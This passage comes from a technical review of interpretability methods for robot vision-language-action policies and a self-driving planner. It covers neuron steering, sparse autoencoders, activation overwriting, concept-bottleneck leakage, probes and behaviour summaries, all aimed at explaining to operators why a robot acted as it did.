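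How many neurons someone would have to read is a separate matter. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, takes its sparsity figures from a single model. Keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer raised that model's prediction error by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the biggest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

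The toy example still applies, but more narrowly. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to a running total that the layers pass along, and the 4,096 numbers in OpenVLA are part of such a total. The total may be as crowded as the toy plane while the contributions to it are readable. If so, an engineer could label the contributions without first decomposing the total. This would not help an operator, because hundreds of labelled contributions per layer do not answer "Why did you stop?". These experiments used language and image models, so the findings still need to be tested on robot models.

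### Speed and direction in a robot's neurons

Some of that evidence is older than the dispute. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, chose to work with single neurons for a practical reason. They needed no additional training data, which robotics is short of. They started from the part of each layer that adds up the neurons' contributions:

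$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i(x)\, w_i$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $a_i(x)$ is how strongly neuron $i$ fires on it, and $w_i$ is the fixed vector that the neuron contributes. Because $w_i$ lies in the same space as the model's final output, the researchers could compare it with the tokens (words and pieces of words) in the model's vocabulary. The best-matching tokens suggest a name for the neuron. For one neuron, they were "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys".

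Researchers sampled ten neurons from each layer of the robot model π0 and ten from each layer of the vision-language model it was built from. They counted a neuron as patterned if at least four of its top 30 tokens had something in common. The two models had similar rates of patterned neurons, so robot training had left much of the network's organisation by word meaning in place, even though the robot model's final output contains no words.

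A neuron with the label "slow" might still have nothing to do with slow movement. To find out, Häon and colleagues picked a set $S$ of neurons whose tokens suggested one idea, and held them all at a fixed strength $\alpha$ while the robot ran. This shifts the layer's output by

$$\Delta = \sum_{i \in S} \big(\alpha - a_i(x)\big)\, w_i$$

Such a change is called steering, because it pushes the activation along a chosen direction without retraining the model. The researchers steered OpenVLA through ten long simulated tasks, with ten runs per task in each configuration and sets of 10 or 20 neurons. Steering the "fast" sets moved the gripper 27.73% further on average than steering the "slow" ones. The difference ranged from almost nothing in some configurations to 148.54% in the best one. Neurons for "up" had about twelve times as much effect in late layers as in early ones.

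The next test used a physical arm, a UR5. The model first needed extra training, on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket and 120 of putting a toy seal on a plate. The height of the lift varied in the first set and the speed in the second, but neither was labelled. Over ten runs per condition, the arm carried the penguin lowest with the "low" neurons switched on. The "slow" neurons gave the slowest movements with the seal. Adding the corresponding word to the instruction had less effect than steering, and switching on random neurons had very little. But switching on the "high" or "fast" neurons gave results much like no steering, perhaps because the arm was already moving in a way the model treats as high and fast.

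The speed test on the UR5 is weaker evidence than it appears. To compare all conditions on identical scenes, the researchers computed the steered movements at each step but carried out only the unsteered one. The test showed that steering changed what the network proposed, but the arm never ran under the "slow" setting. Häon and colleagues also found that a set of neurons could combine "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and an operator would want to know which to expect. They also found that the meaning of a vector could shift between models and tasks.

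### Sparse autoencoders

Other researchers look for directions in the running total itself. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In a common version it works in two steps:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

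The input $h$ is an activation, say 2,048 numbers. The encoder scores every direction in the dictionary (researchers call these directions features), and TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores (often 64) and sets the rest to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the few directions that remain. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize the error $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$. For the toy activation (0.5, 0.87), the ideal code is (1, 1, 0), meaning that the bowl and the plate are present and the cup is not. A trained autoencoder only approximates such a code, but nobody has to specify the concepts in advance.

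An experimenter who knows a feature's direction $d_i$ can add a multiple of it to the activation, $h' = h + c\,d_i$, and see whether the behaviour changes. But this can also disrupt other features. In the toy network, adding the cup vector to an activation that holds the bowl and the plate brings it to (0, 0), so trying to switch on "cup in the way" erases the bowl and the plate. Real layers have more dimensions, but strong steering can still damage more than its target.

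Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, applied the method to OpenVLA and to π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that has a large vision-language part and a smaller part, the action expert, that produces the movements. They wanted to know whether a feature stood for something general, such as grasping, or for a stretch of one particular training demonstration. One of their measures is coverage, the share of demonstrations $E$ in which feature $j$ is active at least once:

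$$c_j = \frac{|E_j^{+}|}{|E|}$$

General features had coverage between about 0.2 and 0.9. They also tended to switch on briefly and repeatedly, as a feature for grasping should, while memorised features often stayed on through much of an episode. Swann and colleagues labelled a random sample by hand and trained a simple classifier to sort the rest using measures like these.

The large majority of features were memorised. A minority were general. Steering these on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, changed the robot's behaviour in line with their apparent meaning across different tasks and scenes. Further training on a small robot dataset increased the share of memorised features. Larger and more varied data reduced it, as did a training method that shields the vision-language part from the robot data.

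This is good evidence for reading networks directly. Two policies can have the same success rate on familiar tasks, one because it has learned to grasp and the other because it replays demonstrations, and an engineer would want to know which is which before the robot is used in a new kitchen. The same evidence also makes it harder to hope that a policy's features will reveal its reasons, since "This resembles part of a particular training demonstration" may be the true account of a movement but gives little reason for it.

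### One task's activations in another task's scene

A robot that puts a can of soup in a basket may have learned the task, or only a route to where the basket used to be. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) moved the basket five centimetres to the left, and their policy put the soup on the floor.

Steering single features can't show how general this is, they argue, because during training each object and its usual location always came together. So they replaced activations wholesale. They recorded a policy while it carried out task A. Then they gave it the scene and the instruction of task B, and at every time step $t$ wrote A's activations over B's in the chosen layers $\ell$:

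$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)}$$

If the activations stood for something like "pick up the cup", the arm should have looked for the cup in the new scene. If they stood for coordinates, it should have repeated the path from task A. With π0.5, the arm repeated that path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. It did so far less often with two other VLAs, SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0%).

On a physical UR10e arm, the same procedure made the robot carry out the recorded task instead of the instructed one in 26 of 26 runs in one orientation and 18 of 26 in another. It never did so without the injected activations, or with random directions in their place. The researchers then moved the block 10–15 cm from its position during the recording. In all 50 runs the arm went to the old position, where it picked up the wrong block if one was there and otherwise closed its gripper on nothing.

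The 99.6% figure comes from tests in which Grant and colleagues overwrote the activations in the last two of the 18 layers of π0.5's action expert, at all 50 positions from which the model reads its next movements. Activations that close to the output may encode little more than the movement itself, in which case copying the old path would be expected. The experiment shows that the task has become a set of coordinates by that point and that nothing afterwards corrects them for the scene. It does not show whether an earlier layer holds something more like the concept of a cup.

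Behavioural results support the same conclusion, at least for policies trained further on LIBERO. With an empty instruction, π0.5 still succeeded 62% of the time on one group of tasks, but only 6% of the time on another where the scene allowed more than one goal. Grant and colleagues conclude that the scene usually determines the movement, and that language matters when the scene is ambiguous.

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, reached a compatible result by cutting connections. When they stopped π0.5 from drawing on the camera images while it generated movements, success fell to between 0% and 4% on all four groups of LIBERO tasks. When they cut off the instruction at the same stage, success stayed at 96.5% or above on three groups and fell to 39% on the fourth, which has the longest tasks. The instruction still affects the movements because π0.5 combines it with the images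 at an earlier stage. Cutting that earlier link reduced success on one group from 96% to 11.5%. OpenVLA, by contrast, failed every time it had no access to the instruction during generation. An engineer who has learned where to look in one VLA may therefore have to look elsewhere in another.

### Borrowed tools, missing names and costly checks

Nearly all these methods come from research on language models, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) warns that they can fail unnoticed on VLAs, because they still return plausible numbers that no longer mean what they do for a language model. It lists seven properties of language models that the methods rely on. For instance, a language model has a single running total, needs one pass through the network per output, and produces a definite word that an experimenter can check. VLAs lack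 between two and six of the seven, depending on their design.

Häon and colleagues' way of naming neurons, for example, works for OpenVLA and for the version of π0 that they steered, because both express movements as tokens in the model's vocabulary. The action expert of π0.5 outputs continuous movements, so there is no vocabulary to compare its neurons with. By contrast, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues found in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* that simple linear methods recovered features related to movement accurately from π0.5 but only poorly from OpenVLA.

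Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the robot run. Every autoencoder scored well on the usual measure, the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

| Layer replaced by its copy | Variation captured | Success without the copy | Success with the copy |
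|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

The copies that captured the most variation harmed performance the most. OpenVLA chooses each of seven movement values from 256 fixed steps, so a tiny error can select the wrong step, and the errors build up as the robot moves. Failed runs typically ended with the arm almost motionless. Because the view no longer changed, the network kept receiving the same input and producing the same near-zero movement. Grant and colleagues saw a similar collapse in π0.5 when they averaged its 50 movement positions before applying the autoencoder. The copy still captured more than 95% of the variation, but success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

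Defenders of direct reading can reply that researchers found these failures by running the robot, and that the remedy is to run it every time. A feature would then count as real only if changing it changes what the robot does. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* also identifies which tools are safe on which kind of VLA, which need a small adaptation, and which need rebuilding.

Running the robot to test every change is slow, however. The effect of a change shows in a language model's next word, but a robot may need hundreds of correct steps before anyone can tell whether it has put the bowl on the plate. Grant and colleagues used more than 420,000 episodes, almost all of which must have been in simulation. Some questions can be answered with quicker checks. *Embodied Interpretability*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, masks one region of the camera image at a time and measures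 how much the predicted movement changes. It then calculates how much of the total influence comes from regions irrelevant to the task, such as shadows or the background. Policies with more of this irrelevant influence did worse in new environments. For the halted bowl robot, an engineer could mask the cup, and then the shadow beside it, to see which one had been holding the arm back. The method shows which parts of the image the network responds to, but not how the network turns them into a movement.

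Naming the features is also difficult. Researchers name a language model's features by reading the passages that activate them most, but a robot's features respond to moments in a movement. Swann and colleagues matched features to video by hand. Jin and colleagues use a program that finds the moments from the robot's motion. It first reduces the gripper's path to the few points needed to redraw it within a set error. These points tend to fall where something happens, such as a grasp or a change of direction. The program then groups similar points from different runs of a task into events, using the camera image, the robot's state and the time elapsed. Finally, it scores every feature by whether its activity spikes, rises or drops at those events. A vision-language model can add a short description, but the description doesn't affect the scores.

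To test the ranking, they turned the top features up or down. In OpenVLA, changing a single event-tracking feature measurably reduced success, and features chosen by the ranking had stronger effects than features that were merely active a lot. In π0.5, changing single features barely affected the vision-language part, while the action expert broke down almost regardless of which features were changed, so the ranking did little to identify which features mattered there. The method also misses anything that doesn't change the gripper's path. If the bowl slips while the arm moves on as before, the method records no event, although the operator would care about that moment more than most.

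Even for language models, fully understanding the network has become less of a priority. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for this, by breaking networks into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to work that may help with safety within about 18 months. That work includes monitors that inspect activations for signs of unwanted behaviour. One reason for the change is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Such a monitor would suit a robot operator better than a complete account of the network. It could warn, for example, that the arm is replaying a demonstration instead of responding to the scene, and the operator could stop the arm without knowing what produced the warning. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an idea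 of how well such monitors might work. Language-model neurons selected without any training detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

### The stove and the hot plate

Even with better tools, names would remain a problem, because a network need not group things as people do. In simulations reported in *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026), π0.5 succeeded every time when told to "switch on the stove" but 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate", though the scene and the appliance were the same. The verb mattered too, since "fire up the stove" worked every time and "turn on the stove" 6% of the time. Saying "dish" instead of "plate" lowered π0.5's success rate by 56 percentage points. The success rate of an older model, π0, was 44 points higher with "pepsi" than with "Pepsi".

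Watts and Cui searched for large gaps and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, though a gap of 98 points over 50 arrangements of the scene is not. On tasks from the model's final round of training, 44% of the pairs of phrasings they tested differed by a significant margin of at least 18 points, compared with 5% on other tasks. Watts and Cui suggest that the model's good performance on trained tasks depends on memorised phrasings.

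A robot given a synonym can head for the right object and still fail the task. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) used instructions that identify a bowl by a landmark, such as the cabinet it stands on, and swapped the landmark's name for a synonym. In one task, 54 of the 81 failed runs brought the gripper within 10 cm of the right bowl. In another, synonyms did more harm than made-up words. The gripper came within 6 cm of the bowl in 37 of 250 runs with synonyms, compared with 119 of 151 with made-up words. An operator who asked a robot for its target might get a correct answer and still not learn why it failed. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports a related result, in which researchers could recover the newly instructed target from a policy's activations even when the policy went after the original one.

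Watts and Cui's remedy is a short list of explicit rules. They scored thousands of phrasings and had a language model condense the results into 10 to 20 instructions, such as "keep 'plate', not 'dish'". A second model uses these rules to rewrite each request once before the robot moves. This raised π0.5's success on its trained tasks from 93.6% to 97.8%, and π0's success by a relative 16–27% on tasks that were not used to derive its rules. The rules describe in plain words how the network responds to language, and Watts and Cui found them without examining its activations. The rules do not explain why the network is sensitive to phrasing, which Watts and Cui leave as an open problem. Fixed rules also cannot capture all of this sensitivity, because adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

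Supporters of direct reading can cite the hot plate example. A probe that reports predicates, or a layer trained to use human concepts, can only return terms its designers chose, while someone who studies the network's own features may discover that it treats a stove and a hot plate as different things. They would still have to explain this to an operator. If they found a feature in π0.5 that responds to the appliance and labelled it "stove", the label could fit every scene in the training data, but the operator would still expect it to cover a request to switch on the hot plate.

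## Translating a network into concepts, predicates and rules

The hot plate example suggests that a network may divide up the world differently from its operator. One response is to leave the network's categories alone and add a second vocabulary for communicating with people. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) make the general case for this in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*. They argue that a system that works with people needs a symbolic interface, even if it computes with something else, because people explain and instruct in symbols. They regard it as an open question whether AI systems also need symbols for their own reasoning.

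They think it would be worse for people to learn to read the machine's internal representations, or for people and machines to exchange raw data, such as highlighted parts of images and recordings of movements. Raw data suits skills that nobody can put into words, but using it becomes laborious once a task has many steps and explicit rules. For example, an operator could teach a robot not to carry a full bowl over a laptop by picking the better recording from each of many pairs, or could just state the rule.

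The symbols also have to come from people. A learning system may form its own abstractions because they make computation more efficient, but Kambhampati and colleagues see little reason to expect these to match human ones. A robot with internal symbols may therefore need a translator as much as a robot without them.

With this approach, engineers don't have to write the robot's reasoning by hand and operators don't have to learn the network's own features, but someone has to choose the terms and ground each one. Grounding a term usually means training a classifier on examples where it applies and examples where it doesn't, and the classifier will sometimes report a cup that isn't there. The list of terms will also be incomplete, so the system should be able to detect when an explanation needs a missing term. If the system outperforms people, a person may lack a concept that the system uses.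 Kambhampati and colleagues suggest teaching it with methods borrowed from tutoring software.

How much these problems damage an explanation depends on where engineers put the translator. They can put it in the decision path, so that every decision passes through human terms. It can also read the network's activations without taking part in the decision, or stay outside the network and describe only what the robot does.

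### A concept layer in a self-driving car

CW-Net (short for concept-wrapper network) puts the translator in the decision path. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional built it, and *Nature* published their paper in September 2026. An earlier preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), describes how it works.

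They started with an existing neural network that plans the car's path. Its input $s$ is a description of the scene, with road users, a map and the route, which a separate perception system supplies. The planner then computes

$$\{\tau_1,\dots,\tau_k\} = G(s), \qquad h = H(s), \qquad z_i = E(h, \tau_i), \qquad r_i = R(z_i)$$

In the planner, $G$ generates $k$ candidate trajectories, and $H$ condenses the scene into an activation $h$. $E$ combines $h$ with each candidate, and $R$ scores the result by how closely it resembles human driving. The car follows the highest-scoring candidate. The planner learned to score candidates from 80 hours of expert driving.

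CW-Net replaces the last layer, $R$, with two new ones:

$$c_i = C(z_i), \qquad r'_i = R'(c_i), \qquad \hat\tau = \tau_{\hat\imath} \ \text{ with } \ \hat\imath = \arg\max_i\, r'_i$$

$C$ is a concept layer in which each unit stands for a type of scene, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". $R'$ scores each candidate trajectory using only the values of these units. A display in the car shows the values for the chosen trajectory as percentages.

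Kenny and colleagues trained $C$ to match labels for the type of scene and $R'$ to choose the same trajectories as the original planner, and left the rest of the network unchanged. On nuPlan, a benchmark that runs planners in simulated traffic, CW-Net scored within 1% of the original on every measure. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) gives the same margin for the published version. Tomov, who works at Motional, adds that the team used an older experimental planner with notable gaps, so there was odd behaviour to explain.

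### Parked cars, a traffic cone and a cyclist

The preprint reports three situations in which the display changed the mind of an experienced safety driver on a closed course or private lot. In one, the car kept stopping shortly before a pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. When the driver moved the car further from them, the value fell and the car drove on.

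In another place the car always stopped beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped at the same spot, with nearly the same pattern of speed and concept values. Across all the tests, the car tended to slow down when the "approaching stopped vehicle" value rose above 50%. Kenny and colleagues conclude that the planner had matched the scene to training scenes with stopped vehicles.

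In the third situation, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and kept choosing trajectories that would have hit them. The car had stopped only because its rule-based backup overrode the planner.

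The cyclist case is the most useful of the three for an operator, but it also shows a limit of the method. The display helped because the cyclist was absent from it. However, a low value could mean either that the planner ignores cyclists or that the concept layer is bad at recognising them, and it took engineers to determine which. The display also couldn't show why the car stopped, because CW-Net explains the planner and the decision came from the backup. An operator would also have needed the backup's reason, which its rules could have supplied.

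Kenny and colleagues tested these effects on more people by recreating the three situations online for 120 participants. One group saw CW-Net's explanation, and a control group saw a generic one that took similar effort to read. Participants then rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. Ratings averaged 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 with the generic one, a very large difference for such studies (Cohen's *d* = 1.58).

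That experiment measured whether people gave up a particular wrong belief, in three cases the researchers chose because the explanation corrected such a belief. It did not measure how often the display would mislead someone whose first guess was right. According to *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (MIT News), the published version added online studies of situations recorded on Las Vegas roads, and the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do.

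### Is the explanation the cause?

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful, because the final decision depends only on the concept values. Kenny told MIT News that this provides "certain guarantees around the explanations". About the wiring, they are right. Once the concept values are fixed, nothing else in the scene can change a candidate's score. (The parked-car test is an exception. It ran on a variant in which the concept layer worked in parallel with the decision path, so there the value was only a reading, and the evidence about the cause came from moving the car.)

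However, the guarantee covers the units, not the names that the operator reads. In the preprint's tests, the right unit switched on in an average of 77% of the scenes with a given label (recall), and an average of 23% of a unit's activations matched its label (precision). If a concept had exactly these averages and applied in 100 scenes, its unit would switch on in 77 of them and in about 258 scenes where the label did not apply.

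Some of those 258 may be due to the labels, since a scene labelled as one type can also fit another. The researchers also trained the published version on 130 million labelled scenes, so its units may match their names better. But if the figure is anywhere near 23%, a unit can cause a stop and still have the wrong name. In the cone case, the unit called "approaching stopped vehicle" very probably made the car brake. It is less clear whether the planner had "hallucinated" a vehicle, because the unit may respond to something broader, such as any scene in which human drivers tend to brake.

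The equations give another reason to doubt the names. The labels describe the scene, which is the same for all the candidates. Suppose the car can either brake or drive on. If the concept layer reproduced its labels perfectly, both candidates would have identical concept values, $R'$ would give them identical scores, and the car would have no basis for choosing. So the values have to differ between candidates. Braking might get 0.62 for "approaching stopped vehicle" and driving on 0.55. The choice would then depend on the difference of 0.07, which the operator can learn little about from the name. Some names might fit one candidate better than another, since a car that brakes early spends less time approaching anything. Still, CW-Net can drive as well as the original planner only if its units hold information about both the trajectory and the type of scene.

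### Leakage

Researchers who study concept layers in general call this problem leakage. The usual name for a network with such a layer is a concept bottleneck model, because everything the network uses for its decision is supposed to pass through the named concepts. Leakage occurs when a unit holds information that its concept doesn't contain. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds. A unit may contain extra information about the decision or about the other concepts:

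$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y) \qquad \text{or} \qquad I(\hat C_i; \hat C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

Here $C_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat C_i$ the value in the network unit for that concept, and $Y$ the right decision. $I$ is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Parisini and colleagues illustrate leakage with a task in which the answer is yes if either of two concepts holds. Suppose that, in the bowl scene, the arm should stop if a cup is in the way or if it has lost track of the plate, and that its concept layer has a unit for each concept.

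| Cup in the way | Plate lost | Right decision | Exact "cup" unit | Leaky "cup" unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Continue | 0 | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | Stop | 0 | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | Stop | 1 | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | Stop | 1 | 0.9 |

The leaky unit scores perfectly on an accuracy test, because rounding its output gives the right answer about the cup in every row. But its output also depends on whether the arm has lost the plate, so a final layer that stopped the arm whenever the "cup" unit went above 0.25 would never make a mistake. If the four rows are equally common, the exact unit carries 0.31 bits of information about the decision, while the leaky unit carries 0.81 bits, enough to determine the decision completely. When the arm loses the plate, the operator sees "cup in the way" rise from 10% to 40% and starts looking for a cup.

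Parisini and colleagues trained networks on their version of this task by minimising $\lambda \mathcal L_c + \mathcal L_y$, where $\mathcal L_c$ is the error about the concepts, $\mathcal L_y$ is the error about the answer, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concepts. With $\lambda = 1$, the values in a unit already varied with the other concept and with the answer. With $\lambda = 0.01$, they followed the answer more closely than the unit's own concept. The causes they identify include weak training on the concepts, an incomplete list of concepts, and units that can hold more than a yes or no.

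CW-Net's units can leak because they hold continuous values. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested several designs, and the one that leaked strongly did so because its final layer read information about the answer from continuous concept values. One of the tests shuffles the concept labels among the examples and then retrains the model. The shuffled labels have no connection with the inputs or the answers, so a model that still gets the answers right must be using its concept units for something else. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a simpler check, which uses only the concepts that should be irrelevant to the task. If the units for these concepts predict the answer better than the concepts' true values do, the units leak. In one of its examples, a model that classifies people as male or female stores the name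 of a basketball team in its unit for "young". A similar test for CW-Net would measure how well "close to cyclist" predicts braking on roads without cyclists.

One remedy for leakage is to train the concept layer separately and round its values to 0 or 1, which Parisini and colleagues say rules out leakage by definition. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such rounding as an ad hoc way to impose the bottleneck the models are named for. In CW-Net, however, rounding would give most candidates in a scene the same concept values, so the planner would often be unable to choose among them.

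*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that this kind of cost makes a ban on leakage a mistake. Real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, and a model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales can only succeed if it gets the missing information some other way. On this view, leakage is benign as long as the model still responds correctly when a person corrects its concepts. Training can encourage this by also minimising the model's error when every concept is set to its true value. How the model responds to corrections also shows whether it uses its concepts to make its decision or merely outputs them alongside it.

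Some critics object that people can't reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its decisions, leaky or not. That is true, but when a model without leakage lacks the concept for a situation, the names on its display still mean what they appear to mean, even though its decisions get worse. A leaky model makes better decisions, but its display may mislead the operator, for example into looking for a cup. Someone who corrects concepts, such as a doctor who knows that a patient has bone spurs, might reasonably accept that trade-off. Misleading names matter more to an operator who reads the display to find out why an arm stopped. Parisini and colleagues worry that leakage also interferes with correction. If a model recommends cancer treatment from local biopsies, and its unit for tumour grade also encodes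 signs that the cancer has spread elsewhere in the body, a doctor who corrects the grade also changes that hidden information.

Another approach takes the concepts from the network itself. De Santis told MIT News in March 2026 that "the model might secretly use concepts we are unaware of". De Santis and colleagues at MIT use a sparse autoencoder to find the features that a trained model relies on most for a task, describe these features in text, and build the concept layer from them. This should make the network less likely to encode extra information in concept units that don't fit it, but the operator then sees the network's own features under human labels, so the hot plate problem returns.

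A concept layer also explains only the last step of a decision. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can show the car stopped because the scene resembled others with stopped vehicles, but not why the network treated the scenes as similar.

### Reading predicates from the side

Translators beside the decision path leave the robot's behaviour untouched. The main tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read one fact from a network's activations. Lu and colleagues trained probes on OpenVLA to produce the kind of predicates that opened the bowl scene. They trained two for each of the network's 33 layers, one for facts about objects and one for what the arm was doing, which made 66 in all. Each probe computes

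$$\hat{\mathbf y} = \sigma(\mathbf W \mathbf h + \mathbf b)$$

Each row of $\mathbf W$ belongs to a single predicate, such as on(bowl, plate), and contains one weight for each number in the activation $\mathbf h$. The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results and a constant from $\mathbf b$. The function $\sigma$ then maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, where a value near 1 indicates that the predicate is true. The probe is used to find a direction that stands for the predicate, like the directions in the earlier toy network.

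The predicates go to DIARC, the control architecture that Thielstrom and colleagues used to explain failures. Lu and colleagues ran the two together as follows:

1. The operator chooses a command in DIARC, which passes it to OpenVLA.
2. OpenVLA outputs the next movement, which the simulator carries out.
3. The probes read activations from two layers, the best one for objects and the best one for actions.
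4. DIARC adds the resulting predicates to its beliefs, and a screen shows them next to the camera image.

Predicates turn green when they become true and red when they become false. After the task, the operator can move a slider back to any moment, which would make it easy to find when an arm lost track of its plate. DIARC can also check the predicates for contradictions, such as a bowl being on the plate and in the drawer at once. Lu and colleagues hope that DIARC will eventually intervene when it finds a contradiction, or answer questions during a task.

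Most layers gave accuracies above 0.90. The researchers had expected facts about objects to be easiest to read in early layers and facts about actions in later ones, but found no such pattern. Only the first layer was clearly worse, and it was worse for every kind of predicate.

Lu and colleagues blame their data for this, and the same weakness affects the accuracies. All ten tasks involved moving a black bowl to a plate, and everything except the two bowls started in the same place each time. A probe could do well by learning what usually holds at each stage of this one job. Lu and colleagues didn't split any run between the training and test data, and they dropped predicates that hardly ever changed, so the probes didn't get credit for the easiest cases. But they didn't balance true and false examples for the remaining predicates. If a predicate is true 5% of the time, a probe that always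 answers "false" has an accuracy of 0.95, so an accuracy above 0.90 is hard to interpret without knowing what a constant answer would score.

The data also came only from successful runs, five per task. The probes therefore had no examples of runs that fail, such as when the bowl slips or the arm stops, which is when an operator would most need the predicates.

### Why a readable fact may not be a used one

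Even a perfect probe would leave "Why did you stop?" unanswered. Suppose that an activation has two numbers. The first, $h_1$, gives the distance to the plate, and the second, $h_2$, is 1 if a cup is in the way and 0 if not. The next layer computes the arm's speed, and a probe looks for the cup:

$$\text{speed} = 2h_1 + 0\cdot h_2, \qquad \hat y = \sigma(10h_2 - 5)$$

The probe outputs 0.993 when there is a cup and 0.007 when there isn't, so it is right every time. But $h_2$ has zero weight in the speed calculation, so the arm would behave the same whatever its value. If the arm stopped near a cup, the operator would see "cup in the way: true" and wrongly conclude that this was why it stopped. The earlier finding in *Encoded but Not in Control* is a real example, since the new target could be read from the activations of a policy that went after the old one.

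Another difficulty is that Lu and colleagues took the labels from the simulator, and so trained the probes to predict the true state of the scene. The screen, however, is supposed to let the operator check whether OpenVLA's internal representation matches the scene. In successful runs the representation and the true state mostly agree, so training doesn't establish which of the two a probe predicts. If the arm later reaches for an empty spot while the probe's output gives the bowl's correct position, the network may have represented that position correctly and not used it, or the probe may be relying on some other cue in the activation. The problem is clearest for the predicate should-move-towards(plate), because its label records what the arm ought to be doing at that stage.

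The natural next step is to shift the activation along a probe's direction until the probe's output is "no cup", and see whether the arm still moves on. Lu and colleagues did not do this, so their results show what information can be read from OpenVLA's activations, but not whether OpenVLA uses it.

### Describing a controller from outside

Some translation methods don't need access to the network's activations. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that answers questions about a robot's policy from a record of what the robot did. They designed it to help non-experts diagnose faults, and applied it to hand-written conditional logic, a learned table of actions and a deep neural network.

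The system describes every recorded situation with a fixed list of predicates. To answer a question such as "When do you stop?", it collects the situations in which the robot stopped and looks for the shortest logical expression that covers all of them and none of the others. The bowl robot can illustrate this with three predicates. Suppose that it never stops with an empty gripper, and that the record for times when it was carrying the bowl looks like this:

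| Path blocked | Plate visible | What the arm did |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stopped |
| Yes | No | Stopped |
| No | No | Stopped |
| No | Yes | Continued |

The first two rows differ only in whether the plate was visible, so visibility makes no difference when the path is blocked, and the rows merge into "carrying the bowl and path blocked". The second and third rows merge in the same way into "carrying the bowl and plate not visible". Together these cover every stop:

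$$\text{stop} \iff (\text{carrying} \land \text{blocked}) \lor (\text{carrying} \land \lnot\,\text{visible})$$

The robot can put this into a sentence: "I stop when I am carrying the bowl and either the path is blocked or I can't see the plate." To answer "Why didn't you continue?", it can compare its current situation with those in which it continues, and mention only the difference. If the path is clear, it can answer that it can't see the plate.

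Such an answer is short and uses the operator's terms, but it summarises behaviour and needn't match anything inside the controller. If every blocked path in the record had a cup in it, the controller might be responding to cups rather than to blocked paths. When the method fails, it can show the operator that the vocabulary is too small. If the arm sometimes stops because of a shadow, but no predicate mentions shadows, the record will contain two situations with the same description and different actions, and no expression can separate them.

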